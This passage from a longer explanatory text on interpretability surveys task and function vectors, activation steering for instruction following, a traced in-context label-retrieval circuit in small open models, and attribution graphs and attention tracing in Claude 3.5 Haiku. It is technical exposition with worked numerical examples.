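Xiong and colleagues compared both kinds of vector with their task operator, which both rescales each head's output and adds to it. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, which scored zero on all three tasks without help.

| Task | Eight demonstrations in the prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
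|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to upper case | 100.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a sequence | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

There is one theoretical explanation for the poor results. According to Xiong and colleagues, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proves that added task vectors can express only rank-one predictors. The outputs of a rank-one linear rule are all multiples of a single vector, so such a rule cannot even swap two coordinates, turning $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$.

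But the operator also acts at many more positions, including the query's own tokens and the tokens of the answer. When Xiong and colleagues confined it to the fixed template tokens in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversing fell from 39.1 to 7.8 percent, so much of the advantage on that task comes from where the operator acts. They also report that a version that adds without rescaling scored zero on every word and sequence task. Addition can still work, since a function vector scored 94.5 percent on upper case in the same model.

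### Instructions and demonstrations

A user can ask for a capital city by writing "Map a country to its capital city" or by giving three examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two methods produce the same internal representation. They extracted function vectors from short written instructions for about 50 tasks. To corrupt the prompts, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text, text sampled from the model, or an instruction for another task.

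In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random sets of 20 from about a thousand heads would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap but are far from identical. Individual heads also had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that more of the model takes part in processing them.

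Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues took this as a sign that the vectors carry different information, but adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. The difference in attention heads is better evidence. However, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors also differ between two formats of demonstration, so some of the gap between instructions and demonstrations may reflect how the prompt and the expected answer are formatted. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation could exist in a form that function vectors do not capture.

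Instructions about how to answer have their own vectors. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran models on pairs of requests that differed only in an added instruction, such as to reply in JSON, a structured data format. The difference of means at the last token, scaled to unit length, gave them a direction $u$. To steer a new prompt, they changed its state $x$ to

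$$x'=x+(\bar z-x\cdot u)\,u$$

where $\bar z$ is the average component along $u$ in prompts that contain the instruction. If $\bar z$ is 6 and the new prompt's component is 2, steering adds 4. For instructions about format, this raised compliance from about 10 to about 30 percent when the prompt did not contain the instruction. With a written instruction, compliance was already 60 to 90 percent, and steering clearly improved it in two of the four models.

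A vector can represent part of a request without capturing its purpose. The vector for "do not use this word" made the forbidden word more likely, evidently because the activations represented the word strongly. Stolfo and colleagues got the model to avoid the word by computing the vector for including it and subtracting that vector.

Vectors from instruct models can also steer base models. In the Gemma-2-2B base model, they worked better than the model's own vectors. Davidson and colleagues found substantial gains in three base models but little or no benefit in the Llama-3.2 base models. At least some base models can therefore use an instruction signal that they do not produce well themselves. In the OLMo-2 models, instruction vectors became more effective after training on example replies and again after training on human preferences, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little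 difference.

These studies used explicit tasks and instructions, so they do not show whether a goal the user only implies, as in the birdhouse message, produces the same signal as one the user states.

### A stress test for claims about heads

Researchers often say that an attention head performs some role when removing it damages a behaviour, its output contains the relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) also tested whether the head's output carries the operation into another prompt. The study used three instruct models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

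An attention head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests on adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the group of five heads it led lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Classifiers could identify the type of question from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82 percent of the damage.

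Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch had therefore moved something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed, although the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

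The models may still have a portable signal for the operation, perhaps in the MLPs or spread over many heads. Quirke's method did detect a known function vector, which raised accuracy from 27 to 80 percent on prompts that left the task open. But the same vector never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, so an injected signal that can set an unspecified task may be too weak to override an explicit request. Hendel and colleagues had overridden demonstrations far more easily, but they replaced the whole state at one position, and their prompts contained no explicit instruction.

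The first test, ablation, can also miss heads that compensate for each other, as Olsson and colleagues suggest may happen when one MLP relies on two heads. If removing either head lowers the margin by 0.2 nats and removing both lowers it by 1.8, testing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. Quirke therefore measured all 31 combinations within each group of five heads. Doing the same for the roughly 90 heads that read the labels in Gao and Gao's models would mean measuring about $10^{27}$ combinations.

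## A circuit traced from examples to answer in small models

Gao and Gao (November 2026) traced one kind of in-context learning from the demonstrations to the answer in the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models had to label short sentences from two classes, with arbitrary words as the labels. Nobody can test $10^{27}$ combinations of heads, so Gao and Gao sorted the heads by what they do and tested each group as a whole.

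One prompt has four demonstrations, each with a sentence, an arrow and a label. Sentences about an omelette and some pancakes are labelled "foo", and two phrases of praise, one of them for a film, are labelled "bar". The prompt ends with a sentence about a steak and another arrow, so the next word should be "foo". Since "foo" has nothing to do with food outside this prompt, the model can only get the answer from the demonstrations.

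The table lists the groups of heads involved in Qwen3-4B, whose 36 layers run from 0 to 35.

| Group | Layers | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 duplicate-token heads | 1–9 | Detect that a label has appeared before |
| About 20 writers | 10–23 | Copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label |
| Pooling heads | 20–23 | Collect the repeat signal at the final arrow |
| 2 query heads | 22–23 | Write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow |
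| About 90 readers | mainly 21–29 | Find labels whose class matches and copy them |
| 24 brakes | 22–34 | Push against the most recent label |
| Copiers | 30–35 | Turn what the readers copied into scores for words |

In most of the tests, the researchers patch activations between two prompts that differ only in one sentence, one label or the query, and record how the margin changes. They compare every chosen group of heads with random heads from the same layers, and confirm the result on new prompts. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B unless another model is named. The prompts contain four, six or twelve demonstrations, so effect sizes are not always comparable.

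### What the model stores at each label

Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt also swaps the right answer, and it lowered the margin by 7.18 nats. Copying the keys and values at the label positions from the swapped prompt, at every layer, reproduces this change exactly. But that would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at the labels, and the labels can affect other positions only through those keys and values.

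Patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 produced 86 percent of the change. For the eight most selective readers, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching the keys raised it by 0.56. The label's identity therefore reaches the answer through the values.

The class of the sentence affects the answer through the keys rather than the values. Gao and Gao kept the labels in place and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, so that "foo", for example, now followed praise for a film. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. In the same eight readers, the change in the keys lowered the margin by 0.55, and the change in the values raised it by 0.10. As a control, substituting a different sentence from the same class moved the margin by only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each label position thus works like an entry in a lookup table,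 with the class of the sentence as the key and the label as the value.

The writers create the key by adding a single direction, $u$, which is the same for both labels, so one number distinguishes the two classes. No single writer accounted for more than 5 percent of the effect, but the top twenty together accounted for 64 to 92 percent.

Other studies found similar steps. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already outlined a process in which the model encodes each sentence, merges the encoding with the label and later retrieves the combination, and it also listed mechanisms that bypass this process. In Gemma-2 2B, *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that lower layers add context to the examples and higher layers combine them, though the first stage matters more for some tasks than others. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*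 (2026) found that in models that combine attention with other ways of carrying information forward, the key also came from what precedes the value.

### How the query finds its match

At the final arrow, the model has to represent the class of the steak sentence. Replacing the query with a sentence from the other class moved the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads moved it by 0.53 nats, or 40 percent as much, while patching random pairs from the same layers moved it by less than 0.05 nats.

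These two heads write in a direction nearly at right angles to $u$, with a cosine of 0.07. The match can still work because a reader applies different matrices to the arrow and to the labels. Gao and Gao used the readers' query matrices and average keys to calculate which directions at the arrow would affect the match. Those directions accounted for 64 percent of the squared length of what the two heads write, compared with 4 percent for the same number of random directions. When Gao and Gao held the attention queries of layers 24 to 35 at their normal values, the effect of patching the two heads fell from 0.53 to 0.04, so this signal acts through those queries.

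### The softmax law

A reader divides its attention among the labels, the other tokens and the attention sink at the first position. Let $N$ be the number of labels in the demonstrations and $n_m$ the number whose class matches the query. A matching label has a score of $L$, and the scale is set so that the other labels score 0. The sink has a score of $L_{\text{sink}}$, and the remaining tokens together contribute $n_{\text{rest}}$. The share of attention that goes to the matching labels is then

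$$m=\frac{n_m e^{L}}{e^{L_{\text{sink}}}+n_{\text{rest}}+(N-n_m)+n_m e^{L}}$$

Suppose six of twelve labels match, $L=2$, $n_{\text{rest}}=2$ and $e^{L_{\text{sink}}}=20$. The numerator is $6\times7.39=44.3$ and the denominator is $20+2+6+44.3=72.3$, so the matching labels get 0.61 of the attention. Raising the sink's score by 3 multiplies its term by $e^3$, from 20 to about 402. The matching labels' share drops to 0.10, and the reader copies mostly from the first position.

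The formula is only softmax with the positions sorted into groups. Gao and Gao tested whether one set of constants describes a head on different prompts. They fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a weak test, because $n_{\text{rest}}$ and $e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$ matter only through their sum, leaving two adjustable numbers for four conditions. A better test was to predict attention on prompts with only one label per class, which were not used in the fit. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

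The law failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the researchers' preset limit of 0.07, nearly always because the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels. In the example above, the formula predicts that going from six matching labels out of twelve to nine out of eighteen will raise their share from 0.61 to 0.68 and lower the sink's from 0.28 to 0.21. In real heads, the shares hardly change. One reader in layer 29 gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, and the most selective readers gave the sink 0.34 to 0.36 at both lengths. Each head seems to give the matching labels a fixed total amount of attention, divided among however many there are, but nobody has explained why.

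### The gate

Most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. Qwen mostly copies one only when some label in the prompt has appeared twice. With one demonstration per class, it retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 80 percent with two and 96 percent with six. It can still retrieve a label that appears only once if the other labels repeat.

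Gao and Gao changed the last two labels in the steak prompt to "vex" and "baz", so that no label repeated. By comparing pairs like this, they found a direction $g$ at the final arrow that separates the two cases. The state's component along $g$, which they call the gate, was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they did not.

The sixteen duplicate-token heads supply part of the signal. On prompts with repeated labels, removing these heads lowered the component from +18.3 to −0.3, while removing random heads changed it by less than one. But −0.3 is only about halfway to −21, and the researchers do not know where the rest of the signal comes from.

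The gate opens by lowering the sink's score. Adding $g$ at its natural strength to prompts without repeats lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by between 1.75 and 3.65 in three strong readers. A random direction changed it by at most 0.2. Adding $g$ changed the score of matching labels relative to non-matching ones much less, by 0.34 to 0.48. In the worked example, a change of 3 in the sink's relative score was enough to move the matching share between 0.10 and 0.61.

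This explains only part of how the gate affects the answer. With the duplicate-token heads disabled, adding $g$ to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When the researchers also removed $g$ from the queries of twenty readers, the margin rose by 0.43. With $g$ added at double strength, the increases were 0.90 and 0.61. So between a quarter and a third of the effect passes through those queries. Gao and Gao say in their discussion that the gate acts on the readers' queries "and nowhere else", which goes beyond what these numbers support.

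Researchers also disagree about whether the sink is an empty fallback. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), which examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, states that every head needs a sink and describes the sink's value as innocuous. But in Qwen3-4B, replacing the sink's value with its value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. Qwen does not add a special token at the start of the text, so its sink holds the first word of the prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

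### Why so many heads read the labels

Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Removing the most important single reader lowered it by only 0.09. A single reader can already distinguish matching labels from the others, though only weakly, so the large number of readers does not mean that each one lacks the information it needs.

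Gao and Gao attribute it to a limit on how much one head can write. Suppose head $i$ gives a share $m_i$ of its attention to labels whose values differ by $\Delta v$. Its direct contribution to the margin cannot exceed

$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, $w$ is the direction that favours the right label over the wrong one, and $\rho$ is the overall scale of the final residual stream. If the share is 0.6, the two lengths are 2 and 5, and $\rho$ is 40, the limit is $0.6\times2\times5/40=0.15$ nats. A margin of 1.3 nats would require nine such heads.

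In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Changing the answer by 1.3 nats could take as few as four, because a head's contribution can go from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads produced half of such a change and 46 produced 80 percent.

The bound explains why one head is not enough, but not why there are about ninety. It applies to what heads write directly into the answer, whereas the readers mostly pass information to later layers. Doubling the outputs of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. Removing seventeen other readers lowered it by 0.89, and quadrupling the outputs of the three reduced that loss only to 0.46. Multiplying them by eight gave a worse result. If output strength were the only limit, the three amplified heads should have made up the loss,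 so the other readers must carry information that these three lack.

### From the readers to the answer

Gao and Gao traced the readers' output by patching it in from prompts in which one sentence had changed class. Twenty readers accounted for 1.08 nats of a total change of 1.80, or 60 percent. Preventing attention heads in layers 30 to 35 from responding reduced this to 0.81 nats, and preventing the MLPs in those layers from responding as well reduced it to 0.39. About a quarter of the readers' effect therefore goes through the copiers, about 40 percent through late MLPs, and the rest directly to the word scores.

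The brakes work against whichever label came last. Removing all 24 raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The model probably contains these heads, even though they make its right answers less certain, because the readers favour recent labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first demonstration and the last. Without the brakes, the model tends to repeat the last label. The correction works on average, but reordering the demonstrations still moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

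Researchers don't know how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, because a preference for recent labels does more harm in those prompts. But after 400 steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same amount of training on prompts with few demonstrations. The readers had become about three times as important in both cases.

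### Running the named heads alone

The researchers then tested whether the heads they had named could produce the answer without the other heads. At the final arrow, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their outputs from a similar prompt, leaving the label positions intact. With rare words as labels, the full model had a margin of 1.14 nats. A set of 79 named heads kept 0.67 nats, while a random set of about the same size kept 0.16.

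They later added 110 heads they had found using meaningful labels, which raised the margin to 2.40, more than twice that of the full model. The sufficiency formula in the first section gives a score of 2.1, whereas a faithful copy would score 1. The omitted heads mostly reduce the margin, so the 189 named heads can produce the answer but do not reproduce the model's confidence in it. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete, but this is true only in the sense that it can produce the answer without the other heads.

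The result also depends on what replaces the missing heads. When the replacement was an average over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. In an early version of the test, the replacements came from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, and the 79-head set appeared to outperform the full model. After the researchers corrected this, the set did worse than the full model.

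### Which parts recur in other models

In all three models, the values carry the label and the keys carry the class. Each model also has groups of readers that matter collectively but not individually. The models differ in many other ways.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the query's class comes from | Two heads carry 40% | Spread over more heads | Spread over layers 10–27 |
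| Share of a class change carried by twenty readers | 57–60% | All of it | 45–54% |
| Late layers relay the readers' output | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Share of the gate's effect that uses the readers' queries | 26–32% | 12–46% | 37–79% |
| Removing duplicate-token heads changes the answer as predicted | Yes | No | No |

In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing the duplicate-token heads moved the gate signal in the expected direction but did not affect the answer as expected. Gao and Gao think those heads also carry other information. Llama's gate is also weaker, since the model still gave a label on 67 percent of prompts where none repeated, compared with 10 percent for Qwen.

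The Llama results also show that testing heads one at a time can miss the effect of a group. Of 288 heads in the upper layers, 271 changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats when removed alone. Removing the 24 heads ranked highest as brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

In saved versions of the OLMo-2 models from different stages of training, the parts appeared in this order: the ability to copy a repeated label, the tendency to withhold a label when none repeats, and matching by class. The one-billion-parameter model never developed the last of these.

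### Building the circuit by hand and by training

The hand-built model has three layers of attention and no MLPs. Disabling its duplicate detector on prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin from 0.83 to 0.39 nats, and adding the gate signal back restored it to 0.84. When the researchers limited each reader's output, the margin rose from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 with twenty. The model follows the softmax law exactly, but only because they built it from that softmax.

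They also trained small transformers with four layers and 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each training prompt used made-up words and newly drawn labels, so the networks could not memorise what a label meant. The networks stored the class at the label positions and used readers to retrieve the label. One or two readers were enough, because each could write a large part of the answer.

None of the first six networks developed a gate. Training always rewarded them for using the demonstrations, even when no label repeated. Gao and Gao then trained five new networks on data where the answer was unpredictable if no label repeated. Four learned the task, and all four developed a signal that distinguished prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. In three of the four, adding or subtracting the signal changed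 the margin by at least 3 nats more than a random direction did.

This is good evidence that a gate forms when ignoring unrepeated labels lowers the training loss. It is only suggestive about Qwen or Llama, because nobody has shown that training on ordinary text penalises copying unrepeated labels in the same way.

### How much of this comes from the weights

Almost all the evidence for the circuit comes from changing activations. Only two calculations use the weights directly. One is evidence that the readers' query matrices respond to what the two query heads write. In the other, a similar calculation for the gate, the alignment has the right sign to lower the sink's score, but it is faint. The cosine averages −0.03 across 89 heads, compared with a magnitude of about 0.015 for random directions, and reaches only −0.09 to −0.11 in the clearest heads. Both calculations also use keys measured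 on prompts, so neither relies on weights alone.

The account therefore identifies which heads do what, and often which of their four matrices carries the signal, but not which numbers in those matrices are responsible. It also assumes that the model can recognise a steak as food. Gao and Gao treat the layers that do this as the circuit's input. They exclude instructions, long tasks and problems with many classes, so the circuit does not cover a request like the birdhouse message, where inferring the goal is the main difficulty.

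### Retrieval or a gradient step

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, and that no step resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent. The separate keys and values are strong evidence of a lookup. The models also failed to learn labels for properties they did not already represent, such as the third letter of a word, however many demonstrations they saw. A general method for fitting rules should have learned at least some of these labels.

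But a lookup resembles a single gradient step more than this conclusion suggests. In the formula of von Oswald and colleagues, one step adds up the demonstrated answers, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. The readers do the same with labels, except that they use softmax and compare classes of sentence instead of raw inputs. The writers also have a counterpart in that study's two-layer network, which first copied each answer next to its input.

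A second gradient step would correct the errors left by the first, so the network would have to compare its own predictions with the demonstrated labels. Gao and Gao found the identity of the label in the values, but no sign of such a comparison. Their results therefore count against repeated gradient descent on this task, but a single step remains another way to describe the same computation.

Other tasks may need more than a lookup. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* studies prompts in which models apply abstract rules to arbitrary tokens. It traces a circuit with a separate abstraction stage before induction and retrieval.

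### Whether a circuit is the right unit

The 189 named heads make up 16 percent of the 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao cite an objection from a 2026 LessWrong post, *What if not circuits?*, that the word "circuit" combines three ideas, that a computation is sparse, has a definite location and divides into modules. They answer that sparsity varies from step to step. Two heads were enough to write much of the query's class, but retrieving the label took about ninety. They describe a large group by the direction it reads or writes, and test that direction against random ones. This is sensible when no single head is indispensable, but it also makes the claim that a behaviour has a circuit harder to refute, because a circuit could then include any number of heads.

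Some behaviours have small circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about grammatical agreement in the part of a model it examined, with a necessity of 78 percent and a sufficiency of 83 percent. Training can make small circuits more common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built to be sparse, in which 14 of 15 further circuits needed no more than 50 neurons to reproduce at least 95 percent of the behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that larger and sparser models can be more capable and have simpler circuits. Because these models are sparse by design, the results do not show that ordinary models contain circuits as small.

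*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits on whether they preserve the behaviour, confine it to one place and contain nothing superfluous. The circuits that researchers wrote into a model by hand met these standards, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

A harder problem for any list of parts is that another list may work equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can do a task with all other connections set to zero. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The search penalised overlap with sets it had already found. Two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored 100 percent but shared only 96 connections. Random sets of those sizes, drawn from about 32,500 connections, would share about 46. Only 11 connections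 appeared in all of twenty such sets.

They also found a set of three connections that scored 86.7 percent by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits that such searches find as causally relevant, but argue that none is the single mechanism behind the task.

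Part of this variety probably arises because the searches use a loose criterion. A set of connections passes if it ranks the right name above the wrong one, and with 32,500 connections to choose from, many combinations might do that without reflecting how the full model works. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this criterion with a stricter one, matching the model's probabilities for every word. The stricter criterion raised the lowest overlap between circuits from 6 to 34 percent. Gao and Gao are less exposed to this problem because they chose heads by their effects in the working model, but they did not check whether a different set of heads would pass the same tests.

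Heads may also be too coarse a unit. In recent work, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models each have one main job and are the natural parts to study. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the work in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but thinks some of the claims about it are overstated. Gao and Gao treat the MLPs, which contain those neurons, as whole blocks in their circuit, though about 40 percent of the output of Qwen's readers reaches the answer through them.

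## Tracing and investigating production models

Researchers at Anthropic have traced steps through the MLPs of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of its neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained substitutes for them that are easier to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and ideally stands for one recognisable property. The autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $f$, then turns the strengths back into a copy of $x$:

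$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second makes every active feature costly, so only a few are active at a time.

An autoencoder can separate concepts that overlap in a model's activations. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart: $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The autoencoder takes the dot product of the activation $(2,0)$ with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving only the first concept, with a strength of 2, and $2\times(1,0)$ reproduces the activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues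 (2023) used this method to extract many readable features from a one-layer transformer.

An autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ as the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

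$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training again balances accuracy against the number of active features. The researchers label each feature by looking at texts that activate it.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a transcoder could replace the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model. The modified model ranked the same next token first as the original did on 50 percent of test prompts. They excluded the easiest prompts, on which the original model was at least 80 percent confident.

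### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contributed to one token of a model's output on one prompt. A substitute that is wrong half the time would be a poor basis for the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values in the original model. The substitute then matches the original model's output exactly, but only because of these corrections.

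With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the prompt's tokens. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose that a feature which favours the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activity 4 and connection 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with activity 3 and connection 0.4, and an error node that contributes −0.3. Its total input is $2.0+1.2-0.3=2.9$, and "Texas" supplied most of it.

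The connection strength sums the contributions of every route from the direction that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads, including routes through the value and output matrices of attention heads. An edge in the graph therefore combines Haiku's attention weights with the transcoder's weights, and does not involve the MLP weights that the transcoder replaced.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand.

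### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features contributed to "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to favour "Austin", and there were also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

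Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself, after fixing their labels and groups. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" stayed mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some substitutions of places that are not American states needed a stronger intervention.

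The California swap is the best of this evidence because nothing in the prompt mentioned California, so later layers must have computed its capital from the altered state. The experiment does not identify the weights that connect Texas with Austin.

Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The researchers hold earlier layers at chosen values when they intervene, so effects on features in those layers match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important test. Ameisen and colleagues also tended to alter several features at once and to choose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. Their graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but were much worse at predicting effects many layers later.

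Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and their explanations of those cases cover only a small fraction of what the model computed.

### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with its letters scrambled, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had activated the features behind the refusal.

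Each graph also covers only one prompt. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could read general rules from them. This worked for small sums, where a feature for numbers ending in 5 receives input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Most other connections were hard to understand, partly because the features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

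The graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin to find out why the model answers only the first.

The fixed attention patterns are the most serious gap in explaining how context steers a model. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. Their graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list but didn't show how the model had picked that option. The steak prompt in the previous section would present the same difficulty. A graph could connect the answer "foo" to the earlier "foo" labels, but it would miss the comparison between sentences, which happens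 in the queries and keys that the method takes as given.

### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this comparison. Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at the reading position, $x_q$, and at the position it might read, $x_k$. Sparse autoencoders split each stream into features with directions $u_i$ and $v_j$ and strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$. Multiplying out gives

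$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\;u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the effect of one pair of features.

A text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary" again. Suppose the second "Mary" has a "Mary" feature with strength 2 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with strength 1, while the earlier "Sue" has a "token after Mary" feature with strength 3 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with strength 2. If the attention head's matrix gives 0.5 for the pairing of "Mary" with "token after Mary", 1 for the aunt-or-uncle pair and 0 for the cross terms, the score is $2\times3\times0.5+1\times2\times1=5$. Kamath and colleagues found both kinds of interaction in Haiku but did not find strong cross terms.

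The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each connection in a graph. This is hard to calculate when features are several layers apart. With 30 heads per layer, there are $30^5$, or about 24 million, possible routes that use one head in each of five layers. The researchers avoided this problem by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. But with this method, the steps through the MLPs were no longer linear, and the connections may hold only for the prompt studied.

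The researchers tested the method on a text that mentions Aunt Sally once and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the key computations of certain heads. Haiku then suggested common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The intervention covered roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, so other heads had been compensating.

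In two further cases, the wording of the request changed where existing heads attended, which is one concrete way for context to select among things a model can already do. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand". The heads that turn "small" into "large" responded to "opposite" features in the query, and suppressing those features made the model offer words close in meaning to "petit". In the question about the war, the heads had a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, and features for multiple-choice questions strengthened that tendency.

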